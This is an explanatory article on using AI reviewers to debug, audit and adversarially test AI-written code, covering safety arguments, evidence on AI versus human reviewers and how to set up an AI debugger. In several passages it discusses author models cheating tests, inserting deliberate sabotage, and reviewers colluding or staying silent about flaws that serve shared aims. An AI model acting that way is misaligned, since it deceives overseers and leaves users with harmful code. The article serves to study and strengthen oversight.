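# Using AI Systems to Debug, Audit and Review AI-Written Software

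## What AI code review is and why it is proposed as a safeguard

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the software that people use. In AI code review, an AI model, called the AI reviewer, examines the change and reports the flaws it finds. It usually has tools to search the rest of the codebase and run the program. If an AI model wrote the code, that model is called the author model. Cross-checking means having one AI system review another's work, and the two systems may be copies of the same model.

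Engineering teams want AI review because it may catch ordinary mistakes before customers do. AI safety researchers worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. They hope AI reviewers will also find signs of it in code that no person has time to read.

### One change, from request to merge

The owner of an online shop, for example, might want a new rule for refunds issued by support staff: "Any refund above $500 needs a manager's approval." A developer gives that sentence to an AI coding agent. The author model reads the payments code, adds the check, builds a screen where managers approve requests, writes tests and opens a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase, held for review before merging). The tests pass. The developer could merge the change now, but the shop first sends it to AI reviewers in three roles.

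An AI debugger looks for unintended errors and may propose repairs. Here it would trace particular refunds through the code. It would check whether the payments system stores amounts in dollars or cents, and whether a refund of exactly $500 goes through without approval, as the word "above" implies. It would also check whether the customer gets the money twice if the connection drops just after the manager approves and the program tries again.

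An AI compliance auditor checks code against written requirements, standards, policies or laws, so someone has to give it the shop's finance policy. Suppose that policy forbids people from approving refunds they requested themselves and requires the system to record every approval. The developer's one-sentence request mentioned neither rule, so code that does exactly what the developer asked for could break both.

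An adversarial reviewer is instructed to break the code or to refute the claim that it is correct. Its task might be to get $900 in refunds from the shop without a manager's approval. It could send a request straight to the server and skip the approval screen, or it could issue two refunds of $450 on the same order. If the second trick works, only a person at the shop can decide whether it is a flaw, because that depends on what the owner meant by "any refund".

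The author model then revises the code, the reviewers check it again, and the developer reads the remaining findings and merges. By then the developer may have read one page of reports and very little of the code. This saves time but makes the developer depend heavily on the quality of the reviewers. A single model can fill all three roles under different instructions, so three clean reports may not be independent.

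### The proposal that no single system need be trusted

The safety argument for this arrangement is that people need not trust any one AI system if other AI systems check its work. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made an early, general version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He was writing about question-answering systems far more capable than any that existed, and he allowed that each of them might deceive its users. The standard objection was that such systems would defeat any checks by colluding to keep things from the people overseeing them. Drexler replied that designers can make collusion hard, chiefly by using many systems that differ in knowledge, role and objective. Several systems would propose answers and several critics would attack them, and a single critic that refused to collude could foil a deception. He applied the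 same reasoning to oversight, where AI systems would monitor the plans and actions of other AI systems and warn people of problems. Drexler restated the idea in AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he recalled that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, had urged him to publish it around 1990.

Holden Karnofsky's version, which he calls "AI checks and balances", also explains why a reviewer would report what it finds. In his example, from Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, an AI system with unintended aims might find a security weakness in some software and save it for later use. Another system, trained with rewards only for finding and patching such weaknesses, would get more reward from disclosing it than from almost anything else it could do. The incentive to disclose would be stronger still if several such systems competed to find what the others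 overlooked. Karnofsky also notes that the scheme could fail if the auditing systems coordinate with the systems they audit, or if the argument between author and critic becomes too hard for people to referee, as when an eight-year-old has to decide which of two adults is lying.

By December 2025, OpenAI was making a similar case for a product in use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) argues that the volume of AI-written code quickly outgrows thorough human oversight, and that such code may introduce severe flaws "whether accidentally or intentionally". It concludes that "we must check" the work of AI systems, and OpenAI now runs an AI reviewer on every pull request inside the company. The paper's claim is more modest than Drexler's. It presents review as one of several safeguards, alongside measures such as monitoring a model's written reasoning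 and actions, and warns teams against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

These arguments rest mainly on two assumptions. The first is that checking code is easier than writing it. Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting a flawed one usually takes a few targeted guesses and tests. In the refund feature, the author model has to get every path right, while the adversarial reviewer needs to find only one path that pays out $900 without approval. But this advantage applies only to finding flaws. Showing that no such path exists can be as hard as writing the feature, or harder, so a review that finds nothing is much weaker evidence than one that finds a flaw.

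The other assumption is that the reviewer differs from the author in relevant ways. This is essential to the argument made by Drexler, who lists similarity among systems as a condition that helps collusion. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are the same underlying model given different tasks. They watch for signs that the model is learning to game its own checks, but concede that there is no clean, direct way to measure this. Code review in everyday use therefore lacks part of what Drexler's argument requires, so his reasoning does not automatically apply to it.

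### How much code AI systems now write

All this is more pressing because people can no longer read all the code. *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a statement by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's newly merged production code in May 2026. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's stock-market prospectus (*Form S-1*, 26 October 2026) puts Claude's share of contributions to the codebase in September at more than 90%, and the daily volume of code per engineer in the preceding three months at more than 45 times the 2024 average.

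Anthropic published these figures about its own product in a document meant for investors. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) pointed out that the prospectus does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, or specify how much of the generated code reaches production without human editing. Anthropic also concedes that no third party has verified several of its internal metrics. The rise from 80% to 90% may therefore partly reflect a change in what the company counted.

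AI generated 75% of Google's new code as of 22 April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has since called the number "meaningless". His reason was that AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. Figures from outside the AI companies are lower and less certain. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, according to EconoTimes.

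For review, the volume of code matters more than the percentage. A reviewer who needed an hour a day in 2024 to read an average Anthropic engineer's code would now need 45 hours a day at the same pace. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an Anthropic study which found that AI agents' working hours overtook those of the company's employees in March 2026, and that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. A company in that position has a strong incentive to let AI reviewers give the approvals, whether or not they are good enough.

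### Four kinds of flaw

Whether a reviewer is good enough depends on the problems it has to catch. The refund feature could go wrong in at least four ways that need different kinds of review.

An honest bug is an unintended error. For example, a payments system might store amounts in cents, but the model writing the code compares them with 500, meaning $500. Every refund above $5 would then need a manager's approval, support staff would complain within the hour, and somebody would fix it.

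A security vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit. For example, the server might trust a field marked "approved" sent by the employee's browser, so anyone who can edit the request can approve their own refund. The author model probably introduced this flaw by accident too. Ordinary use never reveals it, so a reviewer has to think about what a dishonest employee would try.

Test cheating means passing the tests without doing the task. For example, if the tests check refunds of $499, $501 and $1,000, the author model could write code that handles only those three amounts correctly. Researchers class this as a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure without achieving what the measure is meant to track. The test results then don't show whether the code works, so a reviewer that relies on them will misjudge it. A reviewer that reads the code may notice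 the three amounts written into it.

Sabotage is a flaw put into software on purpose, against the interests of the people it is for. For example, the approval check might work for every account except one, because of what looks like a mistake in how the code handles account numbers. Some evidence suggests that AI systems can do this. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* quotes the prospectus's first risk factor, that Anthropic's models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* lists code sabotage among the behaviours that advanced systems have shown in controlled tests. These tests show that sabotage can occur, but not how often it occurs in everyday work.

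An AI debugger's good record on honest bugs does carry over to sabotage to some extent. A sabotaged refund check is still wrong code, and a debugger that traces enough refunds may find the error without looking for sabotage. But a sabotaging author model can choose flaws that the debugger is likely to miss, whereas honest bugs occur regardless of what the debugger is good at finding. If the author model is a copy of the debugger, it can run the review on its own drafts and submit only a flaw that passes. A debugger that catches 90 of every 100 honest bugs could therefore catch none of the sabotage.

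The reviewer's own aims also matter. A misaligned reviewer has no obvious reason to hide an accidental bug, such as a mix-up between dollars and cents, but it might have a reason to stay silent about sabotage that serves aims it shares. Teams also don't get the same feedback about sabotage as about accidental bugs, which produce complaints that show what reviewers missed. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports that Pichai cited a 30% rise in code changes and a fall of about a third in rollbacks (reversals of earlier changes) in the four weeks after Google launched its Gemini 4 Argon model. Four weeks of company data cannot establish that Argon caused the fall, and rollbacks count only flaws that somebody noticed, so a dormant backdoor would not change the figure.

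Code review can also fix a flaw without addressing its cause. When a reviewer reports the faulty account check and the author model corrects it, the shop is safe from that flaw. But if the author model inserted the flaw deliberately, the shop will keep using a model that sabotaged its code unless someone also investigates how the flaw got there.

### Measuring a reviewer

To score a reviewer, a team needs changes whose flaws it already knows. One way to get them is to plant errors on purpose, called seeded flaws. Suppose a team prepares 100 changes, 10 of which contain one flaw each, and the reviewer gives every change a suspicion score. The numbers in this example are invented.

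| Suspicion score | Flawed changes | Sound changes |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 6 |
| Medium | 3 | 21 |
| Low | 1 | 63 |
| All | 10 | 90 |

If only a high score counts as a report, the reviewer makes 12 reports, and 6 of them are right. Recall, the share of real flaws that the reviewer reports, is 6 of 10, or 60%. Precision, the share of its reports that are real flaws, is 6 of 12, or 50%. The other 6 reports are false alarms, raised on about 7% of the 90 sound changes. If medium scores count too, recall rises to 90% and precision falls to 25%, with 27 false alarms.

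The better setting depends on how much each finding is worth. Trębacz and colleagues calculate this as the chance that the finding is correct times the loss it prevents, minus the effort of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the harm a false alarm does. If a real finding saves four hours, any finding takes half an hour to check, and a false alarm wastes another half-hour, a high-score report saves an average of 1.25 hours. A medium-score report, right only 3 times in 24, loses more than 25 minutes on average. With these figures, the team should ignore medium-score reports and accept that it will miss 4 flaws in 10. OpenAI made a similar trade-off, giving up some recall because developers bypass a noisy reviewer.

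AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed change is scored as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The flawed change has the higher score in 693 of them and ties in 162, so the AUROC is (693 + 162/2) / 900 = 0.86. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

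An AUROC of 0.86 can be badly misleading when flaws are rare, because it does not take their rarity into account. Suppose the same reviewer, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, checks 10,000 changes, of which 10 are sabotaged. If only high scores count, it reports 6 of the 10, along with 666 changes that were not sabotaged. Precision falls from 50% to just under 1%, while the AUROC stays at 0.86. At the checking times given above, reading those reports is worthwhile only if catching one act of sabotage is worth more than about 110 hours of work. That may be easy to justify for code that moves a company's money, but not for a change to the colour of a button.

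## Are AI reviewers more thorough than people?

A team deciding whether an AI reviewer can replace a person needs to know how many of the same flaws the person would have found. On short programs, AI reviewers have caught more planted bugs than paid developers, but have also reported more bugs that did not exist. The comparison is less clear for changes to large codebases, because several benchmarks score AI reviewers only against issues that people had already found. People also know things about a project that nobody has written down, and some flaws can't be found without that knowledge.

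In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues for AI reviewers and says that teams should require human review only for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code. He points out that an AI agent gives changes the same scrutiny at any hour, has learned patterns from millions of codebases, and can be rerun whenever a team likes. It can also take in the full file, the tests, the documentation and the history of each function, while a person usually reads only the changed lines. By contrast, human review takes up 10–15% of developers' working hours at large organisations, and authors often wait more than a day for a response.

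Monperrus presents no new data, so his reasons need checking against experiments. Trębacz and colleagues argue that finding one flaw takes less work than writing correct code, and that argument needs the same check.

### What people find when they review code

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application that had seven known vulnerabilities. They were of three well-known types, including SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a field such as a search box. No developer found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not reliably more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so the trade-off between recall and precision applies to people too.

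People miss security flaws in code review partly because they aren't looking for them. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about security in code review, and most did not at first mention security as something they focus on. In one experiment, many developers who had missed a common vulnerability found it once the researchers warned them that it was there. In another, with 146 participants who were mostly software developers, a prompt also helped, but many people still missed a flaw in how the code checked its input unless they could see a familiar kind of attack. A warning can direct reviewers' attention but can't give them knowledge they lack. Teams usually tell an AI reviewer what to look for, so a fair comparison would give people the same instructions.

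Human reviewers seem to catch few deep errors in everyday code review. Monperrus cites studies of Microsoft, where reviewers commented mostly on style, small improvements and questions of intent, and rarely caught errors in a program's logic. But developers also use review to learn about each other's work, and they might find more errors if they searched only for bugs.

Experiments with people also tend to use small tasks. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), for example, practitioners reviewed four Python files with planted faults. The files averaged 77 lines, and each review lasted up to ten minutes. Results from tasks like this could overstate how much people find in real changes, which may run to hundreds of lines in many files. They could also understate it, because developers at work often know the codebase, unlike participants in an experiment.

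### CriticGPT: people and AI review the same short programs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) directly compared people with CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to review short pieces of code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers during its training, since a rater who misses a bug rewards buggy code. CriticGPT belonged to the GPT-4 family, and models have improved greatly since then, so its scores are weak evidence of how current AI reviewers perform. The design is still useful because people and AI reviewed the same code.

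OpenAI first had contractors insert a subtle bug into code from ChatGPT. The contractors then described the bug as if they had caught it in a code review, and this description later served as the answer key. They also had access to an AI critic. OpenAI asked them to check that the critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The check made the bugs subtler, but it also biased the test against AI reviewers, because nobody similarly screened the bugs against human reviewers.

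After planting a bug, the same contractor ranked four reviews of the code, three written by AI and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a review. They then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write reviews that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

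The researchers also added a search step that ran when CriticGPT reviewed a program. It generated 28 candidate reviews, repeatedly forcing the model to quote another passage of code and comment on it. It then picked the review with the highest score, which was the predicted rating plus a bonus for each quoted passage. A larger bonus produced longer reviews, which caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. At the standard setting, reviews commented on an average of four passages.

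The human reviewers came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task, and could run the code and use reference manuals. Contractors from the same pool then judged the reviews four at a time, without knowing which came from an AI model, and nobody judged their own.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, and the judges preferred the AI reviews more than 80% of the time. Ordinary ChatGPT had no special training on planted bugs, so practice on them can't fully explain CriticGPT's lead over the contractors.

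The lead was smaller on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally. Judges preferred CriticGPT's review to the contractor's in 63% of comparisons, but they also considered accuracy, brevity and general usefulness, so this figure doesn't measure only how many bugs each review found. The set included only errors that a human rater had already noticed, and McAleese and colleagues found these less severe than the planted bugs and easier for people to catch. The 63% may therefore understate CriticGPT's advantage on natural errors as a whole.

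CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The researchers therefore had contractors edit CriticGPT's reviews. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, but still more than people working without help. Contractors deleted CriticGPT's comments often and added their own less often, so in this setting they contributed more by removing false alarms than by finding bugs CriticGPT had missed.

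McAleese and colleagues looked through the human reviews to see why the contractors had done worse. They gave three explanations, starting with the most important:

- The contractors made fewer comments when they worked without AI help.
- Some lacked the necessary background, such as knowledge of a particular Python library.
- Some of the planted bugs were very hard to spot.

If short reviews were the main cause, an employer might close part of the gap by paying people to write longer ones, though the experiment did not test this. The researchers also thought some people could surely beat the models. Their result comes from experienced contractors reviewing unfamiliar code, so it may not hold for a senior engineer who has maintained the same system for years.

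The experiment had other limits. The programs were short, and the critic could not search a codebase or follow a bug through several files. The researchers did not investigate bugs spread over many distant lines, as real ones can be. The planted bugs also differed from the errors that models make naturally. Before the researchers added the search step, training on these bugs had taught CriticGPT to leave out kinds of error that were rare among them. A team that tunes its own AI reviewer on planted bugs could run into the same problem. The planted bugs resembled sabotage in that someone had tried to make them subtle, but the tests of deliberate sabotage covered in a later section involve different people, models and tasks.

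### Does an AI reviewer's stamina make it more reliable?

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored halfway through a long change, and the contractors' short reviews suggest that human effort does run out. Interruptions also make human review harder. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025), a study of developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar, identified frequent task switching as one of the main difficulties in their reviews.

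But even with steady effort, an AI reviewer can catch a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next. While developing CriticGPT, OpenAI had a rule about bugs that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which made sense only because results varied in this way. This contradicts Monperrus, who calls agent reviews "deterministic", meaning that the same input always gives the same output. One clean AI review may therefore be partly luck.

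An AI reviewer may catch different bugs each time it runs, which is a reason to run it several times. Suppose it has a 60% chance of catching a certain bug on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that three runs all miss the bug is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, so three runs would catch it about 94% of the time. If the reviewer instead always catches the same six bugs in ten, three runs are no better than one. Real reviewers probably fall somewhere between these cases, and a team can find out where by running its reviewer repeatedly on code with deliberately planted bugs.

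### Many cheap reviews can still be expensive

Repeated reviews also produce more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues found that reviews with more claims were more likely to catch a bug, but that longer reviews were more likely to contain invented bugs and trivial complaints. An extra AI review may cost very little, but somebody has to check what it reports.

In CR-Bench, a 2026 benchmark of AI reviewers on real software projects, the setup with the best recall found about 33% of the known issues, but only about 5% of its reports were right, according to FeatBit's *Are AI Code Review Tools Better Than Human Reviewers*. A developer would have to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw, which would take about ten hours at half an hour per report, the figure in the earlier worked example. More cautious setups produced fewer false reports but missed more issues. FeatBit is a software vendor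 summarising other people's research, and some of the reports counted as wrong may have been real flaws missing from the benchmark's list. Even so, a review can take a developer much longer to check than it took the AI to generate.

An AI reviewer's claim is much easier to check when the reviewer can prove it, for example by writing a test that makes the program fail. Without such proof, a team that runs ten reviews instead of one may only replace reading code with reading reports.

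### Who knows more kinds of flaw?

AI models have seen far more code than any person, and gaps in library knowledge held back the contractors in the CriticGPT experiment. But human reviewers collectively know a lot. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023) examined 135,560 review comments from two large open-source projects, the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP. The reviewers had raised security concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness.

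But that breadth came from many people reviewing many changes. A pull request usually gets one or two reviewers, who may not know the relevant library or type of attack. An AI reviewer can bring broad knowledge to every change, which is an advantage for a payments feature that touches a database, a browser and an outside bank.

Developers can know about a type of flaw and still miss it in a particular program. The developers who found a vulnerability only after a warning already knew enough to recognise it. A checklist for human reviewers might give a team some of the benefit of AI review for flaws like that, but it would help less with flaws in an unfamiliar library.

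### Is finding a flaw easier than writing correct code?

McAleese and colleagues tested part of the claim that checking is easier than writing, using hard programming-contest problems. For each problem, they asked ChatGPT for solutions until they had one that passed all the tests and one that failed. They then gave contractors both solutions, with an AI-written review of each, and 20 minutes to choose the correct one without running any code.

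The AI reviews did not significantly improve the contractors' choices. The researchers suspected this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce the solutions, while the critic got one attempt at each review. They used an early critic without the search step, and did not study in any depth whether more effort from the critic would have helped. The result shows that checking can fail when the author has had many tries and the reviewer only one, but it doesn't refute the idea that checking a solution is easier than producing one. OpenAI later varied the reviewer's budget in an experiment described in the section on setting up an AI debugger.

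*Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025) offers some evidence from easier problems. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 492 short AI-written programs of varying correctness, each with a description of what the program should do. GPT-4o judged correctly whether a program worked 68.5% of the time, and Gemini 63.9%. When asked to correct the code, GPT-4o succeeded 67.8% of the time and Gemini 54.3%.

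Judging was slightly easier than correcting on these figures, but the comparison favors judging because a random guess between "correct" and "incorrect" is right about half the time, while guessing won't produce a working program. Both models are old and no people took part, so the study can't show how AI compares with human reviewers. It does suggest that the ease of finding flaws depends on the model and the task, and that a team shouldn't assume finding them will be easy.

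### What people know that the code does not say

The refund feature in the previous section shows where a person might still do better. A reviewer can't tell from the code whether two $450 refunds on one order should need a manager's approval, and the code may not reflect the shop's other business rules. If the shop promises its wholesale customers refunds within an hour, and a refund has to wait until Monday for a manager's approval, the shop breaks that promise even if every line works as written.

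Operating limits are another example. The shop's bank might accept only 100 refund requests a minute, and an experienced engineer might remember that the shop exceeded that limit during last year's January sale. If nobody recorded the limit, an AI reviewer could read the whole codebase and still approve a change that sends 500 requests at once.

People seem to use this kind of knowledge often. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When people reviewed code by other people, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand the change, such as "Why are we removing the MockTokenCredential in playback?" Another 4–6% of human comments passed on knowledge about the project, such as an existing file that the author should follow. More than 95% of AI comments reported defects or suggested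 improvements to the code. When people's comments passed on project knowledge and included a ready-made edit, developers adopted the edit 76% of the time, the highest rate for any kind of suggestion.

A question about intent can expose a flaw that testing would miss, because the tests may rest on the same misunderstanding as the code. It can also waste time if the reviewer hasn't read the documentation. The number of questions therefore shows that people review differently, but not that they find more flaws.

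Teams can narrow this gap by writing down what they know. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a human reviewer who asked an author to detect a certain computing environment the same way the rest of the project did. The author's version was not obviously wrong, and an AI reviewer that saw only the change would have had little reason to object. The paper recommends recording such conventions in style guides or instruction files that AI reviewers can read. A team could also record the bank's limit of 100 requests, but not decisions that nobody has made yet, such as whether two refunds of $450 count as one refund of $900.

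Human reviewers don't always have the relevant knowledge either. Aðalsteinsson and colleagues found that lack of context was another difficulty at WirelessCar. Developers there generally preferred a tool that gave them an AI review at the start, but their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Human reviewers therefore have the advantage only when they know the project. The contractors in the CriticGPT experiment reviewed isolated programs, so they had no project knowledge to draw on.

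### Comparisons on whole repositories

A test on a real codebase can include this sort of knowledge, but its result depends heavily on where the list of flaws comes from. By definition, people have found every flaw on a list built from human review comments and missed every flaw on one built from faults that got past human review, so neither list can show whether people or AI reviewers find more.

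c-CRAB, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, uses human comments. The researchers started with 1,313 comments on 671 pull requests from open-source projects and kept those that described a specific, checkable problem. For each one, an AI model wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed after the project's developers had fixed the problem. The researchers then gave the human comment to an AI coding agent. If the agent could not use it to produce code that passed the test, they dropped the comment. This left 234 comments on 184 pull requests, which changed an average of 418 lines each.

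Each AI reviewer commented on every pull request, and the same coding agent used the comments to revise the code. The reviewer earned credit if the revised code passed the test.

| AI reviewer | Comments per pull request | Passed, tests that run the code | Passed, tests that inspect the source text | Passed, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7.3 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin Review | 7.3 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
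| PR-Agent | 2.8 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 1.8 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Zhang and colleagues give human reviewers a score of 100% because they kept only the human comments that a coding agent could turn into code that passed. Just before this last step they had 481 comments, and they kept 234 of them, or 49%. The benchmark therefore measures how often AI reviewers lead to the same fixes as people. It can't show that AI reviewers find fewer flaws than people overall, or that they find more.

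The scores may understate how often AI reviewers noticed the same problems as people, because 192 of the 234 tests check the source text for a particular change instead of running the program. In one case, a human reviewer worried that a database field would run out of space and asked for a field type without a length limit. Claude Code pointed out the same problem but failed the test because it suggested a longer limit, which was a worse fix.

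Longer reviews did not reliably catch more problems on the 42 tests that run the code. Three of the four AI reviewers tied at 16 passes, although Claude Code wrote four times as many comments as Codex. Combining reviewers helped somewhat. At least one of the four passed 97 tests, compared with about 75 for Claude Code alone, but a developer would have to read about 19 comments per pull request instead of 7.

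The AI reviewers also found problems that the human comments did not mention. Two annotators read 92 AI comments on six pull requests and judged 77 of them useful. Six pull requests is a small sample, and a useful comment may be about something minor. Still, this shows that a low score on c-CRAB doesn't mean most of an AI reviewer's comments are worthless. The AI reviewers wrote more about unusual inputs and missing tests than people did, and less about design, documentation and ease of maintenance.

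*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) has a similar design and a similar limitation, since it scores AI against what people had already found. The researchers identified 447 improvements that human reviewers had asked for in 179 pull requests, and had ChatGPT review the same changes. ChatGPT matched only 10% of the human comments. It also raised many issues that people had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful, which suggests that the human reviewers and ChatGPT each overlooked things the other caught.

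*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It uses fault reports from a company's short-video service and traces each fault back to the change that caused it. These faults had survived whatever checks the changes went through, so an AI reviewer that catches some of them adds something to the company's existing process. But the list leaves out every flaw that human reviewers stopped before the merge, so a good score on it wouldn't justify removing the human reviewers.

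Zhong and colleagues compare AI with people, although on different changes and by a different measure. They counted how often developers adopted the code edits that reviewers proposed. Developers adopted 56.5% of the edits from people and 16.6% of those from AI reviewers. AI reviewers proposed many more edits, so developers adopted almost the same number from each, about 14,500 from people and 14,600 from AI. The AI reviewers also proposed about 73,000 edits that nobody adopted, compared with about 11,000 from people.

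These figures show that human suggestions were more likely to be worth a developer's time, but they don't measure how many flaws either side found. Zhong and colleagues looked at 383 rejected AI edits that had received a reply. 29% of the edits were wrong, but for another 24% the developer had fixed the code differently, so the AI reviewer may well have found a real problem. Developers may also trust a colleague more than a bot. Some of the "human" comments may have come from people who used AI without saying so, which the researchers could not detect.

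*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that 43.3% of the issues raised by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit were functional defects, meaning errors in what the program does, whereas earlier studies had found such comments to be rare in human reviews. This is consistent with AI reviewers spending more of their effort on bugs than people do, but the human figures come from different code. The share of comments about bugs also doesn't show how many bugs a reviewer missed.

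A fairer comparison would give the same changes and instructions to AI reviewers and to developers who know the project. It would score both against flaws found in other ways, such as through later faults or extensive testing, and include sound changes to count false alarms. Someone would also have to check any report that matched no known flaw, because either side might have found a new one. A company could try this with its own past changes, as long as the human reviewers had not seen them before and the AI reviewer could not see the code's later history, where it could read the fix.

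## Setting up an AI debugger for proposed changes

To set up an AI debugger, a team has to decide what the debugger sees, whether it may run code, what to ask it, how many times it reviews each change and which findings reach a developer. These decisions can change the results a great deal even when the model stays the same. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people had found, half of them during review and half only after the merge. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, named about 36% of these bugs among its first five comments at its low effort setting and about 57% at its maximum setting, which cost 23 times as much.

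Much of the other evidence comes from Trębacz and colleagues, who trained OpenAI's reviewer as part of the coding models GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. They assessed their own company's product, so outside tests are a useful check on their results.

### What the debugger sees

The set-up that uses the least compute shows the debugger only the diff, which is the changed lines and perhaps a few lines around them. In the refund feature, the diff might compare an amount with 500, while the line that stores amounts in cents is in a file the change didn't touch. The debugger then has to guess the unit or leave it unchecked.

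Trębacz and colleagues had people judge AI reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With default instructions and only the diff, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Special training for code review improved the results further. False alarms probably fell because a reviewer that can look up a detail no longer has to raise it as a possible problem. The comparison can't show how much repository access and code execution each helped, because GPT-5 got both at once.

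Many bugs depend on code outside the diff. Yang and colleagues classed only 46% of the bugs in their open-source tasks as visible in the diff. In 800 further tasks from two large private codebases, the share was 23%. After they adjusted for other differences, the odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff. AI reviewers' scores fell by up to 25.5% on the private code, but the visibility of the bugs explained only a fifth of that drop. Some of the rest may have occurred because the models had no chance to learn about these projects in training.

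More text in the prompt doesn't always help, however. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared a short prompt containing the diff and a summary with a slightly longer one that added information about the tests and how the code runs. All eight models did better with the short prompt. *AACR-Bench* (2026) reports that automatic search tools run before the review often picked the wrong code, and the reviewer then caught little except spelling and style errors visible in the diff. Both results favour giving the debugger search tools it can use as questions arise.

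The debugger usually sees the author's description of the change too, which can mislead it. In one task from the browser-testing project Selenium, every model Yang and colleagues tested approved a faulty condition because the description and a code comment both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The debugger needs the description to know the purpose of the change, so a team should instruct it to treat the description as a claim to test. This matters more when an AI model wrote the description, since a model can produce a confident summary with little effort.

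An AI debugger can read the whole repository but report only the problems that a proposed change introduces or exposes. The reviewers in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) had this limit in their instructions, though they could read the full codebase before and after each change. Without this limit, a developer who changes one line could receive a list of every old bug in the file.

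### Whether it may run code

A debugger that can run the refund code can approve a refund, cut the connection, let the program retry and count how many payments go out. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 installed the development tools it needed and built a small test to prove that the finished program was missing a library file.

But AI reviewers seldom do this, even when they can. In the same study, they spent 75% of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code. They opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2% and correctly identified the bug in 56.2%, so failure to open the file accounts for only about a tenth of the misses. In most of the others, the reviewer had seen the faulty code but either didn't object or objected to something else. Running the code might have settled some of these cases, so a team may need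 to tell the reviewer explicitly to run it.

Running the code helps only if the tests are good. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers deciding whether a coding agent's fix solved the reported problem. When the reviewers received organised evidence that nobody had checked, they caught more faulty fixes but also rejected more correct ones. Even a weaker model could review well when it had decisive checks, in this case results from the project's official tests. But a new change has no official tests yet, and Guo and colleagues call the lack of equally reliable substitutes the main bottleneck. As a partial substitute, they generated tests and kept only those that failed on the code before the fix, because a test that already passed can't show that the fix did anything.

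The debugger should run code in an isolated copy of the system. Yang and colleagues ran each task in its own container and restricted internet access. For the refund feature, the copy would need a fake bank. The debugger should also be unable to change the code it is judging. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, the only agent with editing tools was a separate one that made repairs after the review.

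### What to ask it

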